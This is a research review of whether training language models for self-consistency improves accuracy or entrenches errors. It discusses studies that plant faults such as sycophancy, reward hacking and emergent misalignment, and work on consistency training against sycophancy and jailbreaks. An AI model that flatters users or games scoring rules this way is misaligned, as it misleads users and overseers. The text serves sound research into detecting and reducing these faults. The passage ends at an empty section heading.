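Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model keeps its answer when the prompt contains misleading text. On 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, adding misleading text to the prompt reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. A model can therefore answer a question consistently across samples and still be easily misled by text in the prompt.

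Their remedy, Structure-Aware Training, begins with gold labels. They chose 100 facts that Qwen-2.5-32B had got wrong and fine-tuned it on many rewordings of the correct answers. They then froze one copy of this model as a teacher and trained a second copy to match the teacher's answer probabilities, even when its own prompt contained additional text, both related and unrelated to the question.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average accuracy with misleading text |
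|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| After training on gold answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| After training for consistency | 93.0% | 60.6% |

The model learned the facts from the gold answers, and consistency training made what it had learned much harder to change. Consistency training also appears to have slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which fell from 82.9% to 80.1% in the second stage.

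The second stage would work the same way if the teacher's answers were false. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it could reinforce incorrect information "against corrective external evidence". Their results show that training can make an answer more stable with almost no change in accuracy. If the answer were wrong, the same effect would entrench it.

### Where the gains came from

Some studies have reported improvements without gold labels. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) had Alpaca-30B answer questions and then judge its own answers. They fine-tuned it only on the cases where the judgement matched the answer. To stop the model from approving everything, they sometimes asked for a wrong answer or shuffled the options.

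Consistent falsehoods can still pass this filter. For factual questions, the model had to give one correct and one misleading answer and then choose between them. For example, Bruce Willis's real first name is Walter, but a model that had learned it as John would give "John" as the correct answer and then choose it, adding the mistake to its own training data.

Across six tasks, consistency rose from 60% to 93%, answer quality improved by 16%, and judgement accuracy improved by 6.3%. These averages don't measure factual accuracy alone, because the tasks included arithmetic and rewriting text in a different style. On factual questions, consistency training produced no better answers than plain self-training on the model's own output.

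Later methods often add information from outside the model. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) more than doubled the consistency of two Llama models across paraphrases. They used GPT-4, a stronger model, to help create the training data, and it chose each answer from options that included the dataset's correct one. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that expose factual mistakes, and reports that fine-tuning on them improves accuracy when prompts are reworded. Neither result isolates the effect of training for agreement, because both methods also add new training examples.

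The main results with figures or findings for both consistency and accuracy are:

| Study and model | Relation enforced | Gold labels? | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Alpaca-30B | Answer matches the model's own judgement | No | 60% → 93% | Answers +16%, judgements +6.3% |
| Akyürek and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Implication and contradiction | No | Opposing claims both accepted: 34.4% → 19.2% | 63.2% → 73.0% |
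| Calanzone and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Negation | No | 0.34 → 0.48 | F1 0.27 → 0.22 |
| Calanzone and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Negation and implication, with facts | Yes | Negation: 0.34 → 0.82 | F1 0.27 → 0.75 |
| Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini (no training) | Negation and paraphrase, among others | No | Fewer violations | No reliable change |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-32B (second stage) | Same answer in different contexts | Yes, in the first stage | Accuracy with misleading text: 30.9% → 60.6% | 92.4% → 93.0% |

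The rows measure different things, so the sizes of their changes are not comparable. Consistency rises in every row, but accuracy rises substantially in some, barely changes in others and falls in one. Calanzone and colleagues' results suggest that facts make a large difference, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment nearly all the gain in accuracy came before the consistency stage. The strongest evidence that agreement itself improves accuracy is the 6-point effect of the consistency step in deductive closure training, measured on a model released in 2023. Among newer label-free methods, Internal Coherence Maximization came close to gold labels on TruthfulQA, though its consistency rule drew on those labels.

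### What average scores can hide

A score that leaves out refusals or counts them as truthful can rise while a model gives fewer correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. After training, it refuses 50 questions, including 10 it used to get right, and answers 40 of the other 50 correctly. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 50% to 80%, and a truthfulness score that counts every refusal as truthful rises from 50% to 90%. Xu and colleagues calculate accuracy only over answers that name something and report the share of such answers separately. Both figures are needed to interpret the result.

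Consistency scores can also be misleading. Calanzone and colleagues' measure of implication consistency includes only rules whose premise the model accepts, so a model that rejects most premises is tested on few rules. About 90% of the BeliefBank statements were false, and one model learned to label almost every statement false. Its F1 score was 0.03, but its implication consistency was 0.72.

The most important trap for detecting entrenchment is that accuracy averaged over paraphrases can rise when occasional slips disappear, even if false beliefs become more stable. One way to expose this is to sort the questions before training by how the model answers them. Here is an invented example with 100 questions, each asked in ten wordings:

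| Model's answers before training | Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 60 | 85% | 98% |
| Mostly wrong, but not always | 20 | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong every time | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 100 | 57% | 61% |

After consistency training, overall accuracy rises by about 4 points because the model makes fewer occasional errors on questions it mostly gets right. On questions it mostly gets wrong, it loses two-thirds of its correct answers, so its errors become more entrenched even though average accuracy improves.

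Researchers would need to use one set of answers to sort the questions and a fresh set to measure accuracy before training. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting it wrong ten times in a row. Without fresh answers, accuracy on such questions would seem to improve after training even if nothing had changed. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned on the same number of statements, but without the consistency step, would separate the effect of agreement from that of extra training.

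When a model always gets a question wrong, its accuracy is already zero and cannot show whether training has entrenched the error. Researchers could instead measure how much probability the model assigns to the false answer. They could also reverse Xu and colleagues' test by putting correct evidence in the prompt and counting how often the model changes its answer. If it changed its answer less often after training, its errors would have become harder to correct.

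## Consistency training on models with planted faults

In an ordinary model, it is hard to know in advance which false answers to watch. Africa and Mani avoided this problem by planting a known fault in each model before consistency training. They made 108 versions of seven open models (7 to 70 billion parameters), each with one of four faults, and measured how often the fault appeared before and after consistency training. In one group, the fault was confirming users' wrong arithmetic, which makes those models a direct test of whether consistency training entrenches false answers.

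### Four faults and seven methods

To plant sycophancy, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on about 20 greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. For example, if a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, a sycophantic model agrees, although the answer is 6.

Reward hacking means satisfying a scoring rule without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that works only on the known test cases. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training data, here risky financial advice, to unrelated questions. The fourth fault was a spurious correlation between any mention of "ambiance" and a positive rating, which the models learned from filtered restaurant reviews.

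Five of the consistency methods produce pseudo-labels, on which the faulty model then fine-tunes:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in at least one other format.
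- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then an improved version.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the text.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same output with the cue as without it.
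- Activation consistency training (ACT) does the same for the model's internal activations.

### Which faults became rarer

The table counts the training runs in which a fault became less frequent. The column for 70-billion-parameter models covers only the pseudo-label methods.

| Planted fault | Average rate before | Reduced, all methods | Reduced, pseudo-label methods | Reduced, 70 billion parameters |
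|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) | 10 of 10 |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) | 0 of 10 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) | 9 of 10 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) | 4 of 10 |

Sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the runs. In each of the others, it either rose or stayed the same. Some sycophantic models probably started near 100%, where the rate had little room to rise.

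The result for reward hacking depends heavily on BCT and ACT, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. Excluding them, reward hacking fell in 53% of runs, which could easily be chance. The average changes, in percentage points, show the same contrast. They come from models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a control that fine-tunes the model on a single unselected answer to each prompt.

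| Method | Emergent misalignment | Reward hacking | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 0.0 | −2.8 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | +0.2 | −27.7 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −1.4 | −2.0 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −5.3 | −11.6 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.9 | −1.5 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −17.5 | −48.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −17.2 | −55.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
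| Control | −0.8 | −7.1 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

The pseudo-label methods raised sycophancy by an average of 4.1 points across the five smaller models, but almost all of that rise came from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points, so the other four models must have averaged close to zero. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the average change was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects a model from this effect, though the comparison involves only one pair of models.

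At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking did not fall in any of the ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average. The runs started from only two faulty models, each trained by five methods, so they are weaker evidence than runs from ten separate models would be. Africa and Mani call the findings at this scale exploratory.

### Damage from BCT and ACT

BCT and ACT had by far the largest effects on reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but they may also have damaged the models. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the models averaged 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, compared with 52–53% after the other methods. On GPQA, where guessing also gives 25%, they scored 1.5% after BCT and 5.0% after ACT. Scores that far below chance usually mean that a model isn't giving answers in a usable form. Such a model may also be unable to write the code it would need to cheat on a test.

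The same caution applies to TruthfulQA. Models scored 1.2% after BCT and 6.0% after ACT, compared with 35–39% after the other methods. General damage to the models explains the two low scores at least as well as a loss of truthfulness does. Africa and Mani don't report TruthfulQA or MMLU scores from before consistency training, so readers cannot tell from these results whether any of the seven methods made the models more or less truthful.

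These averages also seem to contain an error. For the same 482 runs of the pseudo-label methods, the average MMLU score is 52% in a table grouped by method but 33% in a table grouped by model. For TruthfulQA, the two averages are 37% and 11%.

### Selecting the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani proved a result about methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. If the model draws $k$ independent answers with scores $S_1, \dots, S_k$, the probability that the selected answer shows the fault is

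$$\mathbb{E}\left[\eta\left(\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right)\right]$$

For a single answer, it is $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_1)]$. The highest of several scores tends to be larger than a single score, because for any threshold $t$

$$P(\max(S_1, \dots, S_k) \le t) = P(S_1 \le t)^k \le P(S_1 \le t)$$

If higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to show the fault as lower-scoring ones, selection leaves the fault as common as before or makes it more common. If they are no more likely to show it, selection leaves it as common or makes it less common. In both cases, the effect can only grow with $k$.

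When Africa and Mani sorted answers by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 points from the lowest scores to the highest, so selecting answers by score can change the fault rate only slightly. Suppose the rate rises steadily from 45% for the lowest-scoring answers to 55% for the highest. A single answer would then show the fault 50% of the time, and the highest-scoring of three would show it 52.5% of the time. That 2.5-point shift is far too small to explain the 27.7-point fall in reward hacking with diverse decoding.

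Selection may be strong enough to explain the smaller effects, such as the 4.2-point rise in sycophancy with self-confidence. The proposition also describes only the selected answers, not the model trained on them, and fine-tuning could enlarge a small difference. In the main experiments, only self-confidence and diverse decoding choose the highest-scoring of several answers, and diverse decoding doesn't draw its answers independently from one distribution.

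One curve, for the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, did slope clearly, with higher-scoring answers less likely to show reward hacking. Africa and Mani read this as a sign that selection would amplify the fault, but their own proposition implies that selection would reduce it. Reward hacking did fall in that model, by 14.9 points on average.

In a further experiment on reward hacking, they varied the number of sampled answers from 1 to 16. With a single answer, which involves no selection, the fault fell by 14.6% to 22.0%, about as much as with any larger number. These are probably relative changes. The stated starting rate of 22.78% is 41 out of 180, and nearly all the reported changes are multiples of 1/41. A fall of 22.0% would then be nine fewer faulty answers in 180, or 5 percentage points. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the starting rate for this model at about 76%.)

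### Training on single unselected answers

In the control, the model trains on its own greedy answer to each prompt, with no consistency step. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Africa and Mani conclude that much of the reduction in these faults comes from a shift in the training text, because pseudo-labels differ as a group from the answers the model would normally sample.

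Sycophancy, by contrast, barely changed on average in the control, while four of the five pseudo-label methods raised it. Africa and Mani attribute the rise to scoring and selection. But self-rewarding and self-refinement don't choose between competing answers, so selection in the strict sense cannot explain their increases. Part of the difference could also arise because the control uses greedy answers while several methods use random sampling.

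Multi-view consistency offers the cleanest comparison with the control because it also starts from greedy answers but filters them for agreement. On matched models and seeds, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control ($p = 0.042$). This is the study's most direct evidence that filtering for agreement can strengthen a false habit. The evidence is only suggestive, because multi-view consistency was the only one of the five pseudo-label methods to differ significantly from the control on sycophancy, and the difference would not remain significant after correction for testing all five.

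Selecting answers with a separately trained reward model did not solve the problem. When Africa and Mani did this, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average.

### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani argue that the same training weakens reward hacking and strengthens sycophancy because reward hacking is brittle and sycophancy is stable. Pressure for a model's answers to agree with each other can remove cheating that appears in only some of them, while sharpening can strengthen a steady habit of agreeing with the user.

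The evidence comes from comparing the pseudo-labels of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model on the same prompts. The two models' pseudo-labels diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking answers took many forms.

This comparison tests the explanation only indirectly, because it measures agreement between two models, while the hypothesis is about whether one model behaves consistently across samples and rewordings. The sycophancy prompts are also all arithmetic problems of one kind, which leaves less room for variation.

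The other results fit the idea less well. Relying on the word "ambiance" seems a simple and stable habit, but consistency training did not systematically strengthen it. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking rose at 70 billion parameters because larger models cheat more coherently, but they did not measure this. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to measure how stable each fault is before training and use that to predict whether training will strengthen or weaken it.

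### How much the sycophancy test can show

All four faults are artificial, and Africa and Mani say it is an open question whether such faults behave like those that arise naturally. This is most concerning for sycophancy, because training on about 20 examples repeated ten times may produce a much narrower behavior than the tendency to flatter users that ordinary models develop.

The prompts used for consistency training may also matter. For emergent misalignment, Africa and Mani set aside half of the planting data for consistency training. If they did the same for sycophancy, the users in those prompts were right, and the pseudo-labels mostly confirmed correct answers. Consistency training would then have reinforced the same pattern that planted the fault. However, the control's average change in sycophancy was close to zero, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

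Some figures also differ between the main text and the appendix. The main text gives a total of 602 runs and the appendix tables add up to 682, because the main text has 80 runs for BCT and ACT combined and the tables have 80 for each. The share of runs in which diverse decoding reduced reward hacking is 80% in one place and 74% in another, depending on whether the two largest models are included. Neither difference changes the direction of the results. A larger mismatch concerns StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, on which average scores rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The main text describes this as a loss of safety, which is correct on the scale it gives, but a passage in the appendix describes it as safety restored.

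### Studies in which sycophancy fell

Consistency training has reduced sycophancy in models without planted faults. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* and tested it on GPT-3.5. They collected the model's step-by-step answers to multiple-choice questions, added a user's suggested answer to each question, and fine-tuned the model to respond as it had before. On new datasets, a wrong suggestion made the original model 23 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested option. BCT reduced this effect by 86%, to 3 points, compared with 16 points for a control model trained on the same kind of answers without suggestions in the questions.

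This training used no gold labels. Instead, the model learned to copy its own answers to the neutral questions, and between 59% and 91% of those answers were correct, depending on the dataset.

| Prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61.7% | 59.4% |
| With a wrong suggestion | 48.0% | 59.0% |

Accuracy under a wrong suggestion rose only to the level of accuracy on neutral prompts. BCT taught the model to ignore the suggestion without teaching it any new answers. The gain was also fairly specific, because the trained model was no more consistent across paraphrases of a question than before.

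Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated the test with newer models and introduced ACT. They measured how often a model avoided the wrong answer a user suggested on MMLU questions, and how accurately it answered the same questions without suggestions.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | After BCT | After ACT | MMLU: before | After BCT | After ACT |
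|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods reduced sycophancy in the four Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Sycophancy fell much less in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less sycophantic to begin with. MMLU scores changed by less than 3 points in every case, so BCT and ACT don't always damage a model. The near-chance scores in the planted-fault study probably came from its particular models or settings.

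Africa and Mani attribute the conflicting results to the quality of the training targets. Ordinary models usually answer neutral prompts without sycophancy, so copying those answers spreads good behaviour. They argue that a model with planted sycophancy is often sycophantic even on neutral prompts. Irpan and colleagues warn that their own methods also assume good behaviour on neutral prompts and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. When training against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, they used only requests that the model refused when asked plainly.

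The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Africa and Mani's example, the neutral prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The user offers no opinion, so the model's answer may be wrong but cannot be agreement with the user. Africa and Mani planned to measure accuracy on such questions but report no results, so it is unclear how often the targets were false. General damage could also have contributed to the rise in sycophancy under BCT and ACT.

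Later work supports the more favourable results for ordinary models. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which Africa also worked on, tested four consistency methods on instruction-tuned models. The best one trains the model to distribute its attention over the words of a prompt in the same way with and without a misleading cue, and it removed about 98% of the effect of a suggested answer. But none of the methods worked on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic.

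They also found that training can cause harm when the behaviour it stabilises is wrong for another situation. BCT against frustration taught one model to respond calmly to repeated rejection, but it also raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. The model appeared to have learned to stay engaged under pressure, which is harmful when it should refuse.

These studies do not show whether training a model to resist suggestions also makes it harder to correct. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answers at random during training, so some were right. When the model's neutral answer was wrong and the user's suggestion was right, BCT trained the model to keep its mistake. But their tests used only wrong suggestions. When they asked the model "Are you sure?" about a correct answer, it abandoned the answer 17% of the time after BCT, compared with 50% before. They did not test whether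 it holds on to wrong answers just as firmly.

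## Comparisons of training with and without outside evidence

An anchor is any outside evidence of truth that developers add to a consistency objective, such as gold labels or the output of a program or proof checker. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) provide the cleanest comparison of training with and without an anchor in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything when consistency was the only goal, but stayed accurate when they added gold labels.

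### One answer to every question

MedGemma answered "yes" when asked whether a chest X-ray showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), but "no" when asked whether pleural fluid was present. It changed its answer in this way on 14.6% of 158 yes-or-no test questions.

Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" under two wordings. The agreement loss is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in the two directions:

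$$L_{\text{agree}} = \tfrac12\left[D(p \,\|\, p') + D(p' \,\|\, p)\right]$$

The second loss uses the gold label $y$:

$$L_{\text{acc}} = -\ln p(y) - \ln p'(y)$$

The full objective is $L_{\text{agree}} + \lambda L_{\text{acc}}$, and Sadanandan and Behzadan set $\lambda$ to 1. The table shows what each loss would be if half of the correct answers were "Yes" and the model treated both wordings alike.

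| Model's behaviour | Agreement loss | Average accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% "Yes" to every question | 0 | 4.62 |
| 50% "Yes" to every question | 0 | 1.39 |
| 90% on the wrong answer | 0 | 4.61 |
| 90% on the correct answer | 0 | 0.21 |

They trained the model on 500 labelled pairs of questions from one collection of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, and also tested it on another, PadChest.

| Test set | Answers that changed with the wording | Accuracy |
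|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (158 questions) | 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| PadChest (250 questions) | 13.6% → 7.8% | 66.4% → 69.4% |

Both changes in accuracy are small enough to be random noise. Without the accuracy loss term, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing during the first pass through the data.

The model collapsed even though it started out 84% accurate. It could have reached near-perfect agreement by keeping most of its answers and settling on one answer for the few questions where they varied. Starting with an accurate model therefore doesn't guarantee that training will end at a good solution.

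The evidence comes from one model, and the paper gives few details of the failed run. The experiment shows that labels can prevent a collapse, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement loss improves on ordinary training with labels, because Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't train a model on the accuracy loss alone. They mention that larger values of $\lambda$ brought smaller gains in consistency, which suggests that the agreement loss had some effect.

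### Three ways to combine objectives

The MedGemma objective is a weighted sum of consistency and an ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}$, one of three ways Pres and colleagues propose to combine the two. The weight sets how much accuracy the training may give up for agreement.

A hard constraint allows no such trade, because $\mathcal{L}$ is maximised only over models whose answers never break the rule. This is difficult to achieve by training in small steps, so developers usually apply the constraint when the model answers. For example, they may discard inconsistent sets of answers and sample again, which would still let through a set of consistent falsehoods.

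The third way is projection. It looks for the distribution $q$ that is closest to the model's own among the set $Q$ of distributions that obey the rule, and then trains the model towards it:

$$\max_\theta \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)\right]$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward the model for moving away from consistency.)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that all bats are blind and 80% confident that fruit bats are not. If the two answers are independent, projection sets the probability of both claims being true to zero and scales up the probabilities of the other combinations in proportion.

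| All bats are blind | Fruit bats are blind | Before | After projection | After a gold label on fruit bats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 |
| false | false | 0.08 | 0.29 | 1 |

Projection raises the probability that the model calls fruit bats blind from 20% to 71%, because it changes the model's original probabilities as little as possible. A single gold label saying that fruit bats are not blind leaves only the last row, which also corrects the claim about all bats.

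### What each addition supplies

A penalty for departing from the original model limits drift during training but preserves the model's misconceptions. In the earlier sharpening example, a fixed penalty only stopped the wrong answer's probability from rising past 0.64.

Training a model to match the answers of a frozen copy of itself, as bias-augmented consistency training does, has a similar effect. The frozen copy's answers differ from question to question, so the model cannot match them by always saying "Yes".

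A few gold labels can settle which side of a probe means "true". If a probe is 90% accurate when read the right way round, one randomly chosen label will give the right reading 90% of the time, and a majority of three will do so 97% of the time. A probe with 70% accuracy needs more labels, because a majority of three gives the right reading only 78% of the time, while a majority of 11 does so 92% of the time.

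Correcting a shared misconception requires labels on the questions people get wrong. Suppose popular belief is right about 90% of the questions in a set. Twenty randomly chosen labels would include about two that distinguish popular belief from the truth, with a 12% chance of including none. Labeling questions on which the two are known to differ would be much more efficient.

### Votes weighted by a code check

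For many maths problems, running a program can provide outside evidence without a gold label. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second language model reads each sampled solution and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the sampled answer, that sample counts as $\omega$ votes instead of one. Training then rewards every sample whose answer matches the winner of the weighted vote. The main model did best with $\omega = 5$.

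Suppose 30 samples give a wrong answer and 12 give the correct one, and each sample that passes the check counts as five votes instead of one. If six of the correct samples pass and none of the wrong ones do, the correct answer wins by 36 votes to 30. If three of the wrong samples also pass, the correct answer loses by 36 to 42.

False majorities are more common on harder tests, but the code check changed the majority answer less often on them. It did so on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems, 10.8% of AMC competition problems and 5.4% of AIME 2024 problems. A check can only select an answer that the model has produced, and the model may produce few correct samples on the hardest problems.

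The check nevertheless improved accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and test. The table compares training on plain majority votes with training on weighted votes for three of the five models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% → 17.1% | 31.3% → 34.2% | 61.6% → 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% → 40.0% | 71.7% → 74.2% | 88.4% → 89.5% |

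AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of five percentage points is one and a half problems. About half of that gain came without running any code. The first model in the table reached 18.3% when the second model only judged the solutions.

The check was surprisingly inaccurate. On that model's samples, its verdicts were right 73.2% of the time, and only about a quarter of the answers it passed were correct. It still helped because it passed about 52% of correct answers and, as these figures imply, about 24% of wrong ones. A correct sample therefore counted as about 3.1 votes on average, and a wrong one as about 1.9, so the correct answer wins if it has at least 63% as many samples as its strongest rival. With 35 samples it would beat a wrong answer that had 50, but with 20 it would not. This assumes that popular wrong answers pass no more often than other wrong answers, which may be optimistic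 if the second model tends to make the same mistakes.

The gain was larger when the check was more reliable. A logic solver can test proposed solutions to puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on majority votes alone lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%.

A model can sometimes check its own work when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on puzzles that ask for a sum reaching a target number, and rewarded solutions that the model itself judged correct. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own judge, but later recovered. An instruction-tuned model improved from above 60% to above 80%, while its base version improved with only one of two checking prompts.

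### Repairs that use only the model's answers

Other researchers have tried to make majority rewards safer without any outside evidence. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, made three changes:

- Every answer that appears among the samples earns some reward, with more for common answers.
- If no answer appears at least three times in 16 samples, training makes all of the samples less likely.
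- Questions on which the original model agreed with itself have more influence on the training.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 maths problems from DAPO. The averages below for the four maths tests are calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

| Training | Four maths tests | With two science tests added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 38.0% |
| Majority answers | 40.0% | 42.2% |
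| RESTRAIN | 46.1% | 51.0% |
| Gold labels | 49.0% | 51.4% |

RESTRAIN almost matched training on gold labels overall, mainly because it did better on the science tests. In maths, training on gold labels was about three points ahead. With another model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, training on gold labels scored 39.6% across all six tests, compared with 35.8% for RESTRAIN.

The first change mattered most. When Yu and colleagues again rewarded only the majority answer but kept the other two changes, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model's.

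A simplified version of the method shows why it helps mostly with uncertain votes. Suppose a question has two answers, and the more common one has a share $f$ of the samples. Under an ordinary majority reward, samples with that answer score $1-f$ above the average. If each answer instead earns a reward equal to its share of the vote, they score

$$f - \left[f^2 + (1-f)^2\right] = (1-f)(2f-1)$$

above the average. The push towards the majority answer is therefore multiplied by $2f-1$, the margin of victory. With a vote of 10 to 6, the push is only a quarter as strong as before, so a mistaken majority does less damage. With a vote of 15 to 1, it is still 87.5% as strong. If the 15 are wrong, the method entrenches their answer almost as quickly as ordinary majority training would.

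The other two changes don't help with confident errors either. Fifteen matching samples are far too many to trigger the penalty, and the last change gives questions with that much agreement more influence. Yu and colleagues also tried raising the penalty's threshold to five or eight matching samples, which penalised questions with more agreement, and accuracy fell.

In *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models compare two replies to a user and choose the better one. Each new pseudo-label depends on the current vote and the average of earlier pseudo-labels for the same pair, so a narrow change in the vote doesn't immediately change the label. If the vote and the average cancel out, the pair gets no label.

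| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Majority answers | 71.7% |
| Current and past votes | 72.2% |
| The same, with a reward for similar explanations | 73.5% |
| Human labels | 72.5% |

The full method slightly outperformed human labels here, perhaps because people often disagree about which reply is better. But memory also makes old mistakes harder to correct. If every earlier pseudo-label for a pair was wrong, even a unanimous vote for the right reply can at most cancel them at first. As with RESTRAIN, there is no way to tell from the votes alone that a steady majority is wrong.

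### How many gold labels are enough

The number of labels needed depends on what they are for. A handful can orient a probe. In MedGemma, 500 labelled pairs were enough to prevent the collapse, although Sadanandan and Behzadan did not try fewer.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison for training in mathematics in *TraPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different mixtures of labelled and unlabelled problems. The scores are averages over six maths tests.

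| Method | Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best label-free method | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3% |
| Gold labels only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% |
| Simple mixture | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0% |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% |

Training on 1,000 labelled problems helped more than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones. Adding 3,000 unselected, unlabelled problems to the labelled set raised the score by only 0.6 points, so a few labels do not automatically make the remaining pseudo-labels useful.

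TraPO selects unlabelled problems by how the model's answers change during training. After each pass through the data, it records the share of samples that match the gold label for each labelled problem, and the share that match the majority answer for each unlabelled problem. It then trains on the unlabelled problems whose curves of this share over training are most similar in shape to the average curve for labelled problems.

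This selection can't establish that any particular majority answer is correct. Agreement can also rise on a false answer, and the comparison can score very different curves as similar. A curve that goes from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6 has a similarity of 0.99 to one that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 to 0.95, where 1 means the same shape. The method could still work if false majorities tend to produce less typical curves.

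With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO did better on every test than ordinary training on 45,000 labelled problems. Pseudo-labels are unlikely to be better than correct labels, so some of the advantage may come from choosing more useful problems.

Choosing which problems to label may also help. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies this with gold labels for 20% of the DAPO problems (roughly 3,500) and majority answers for the rest. The strategies it compares include labelling problems at random and labelling those on which the model's answers vary most. Choosing by variation would miss problems on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

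All of these figures come from mathematics or X-rays. None of the experiments measured how many labels it takes to correct common misconceptions.

### When the anchor is wrong

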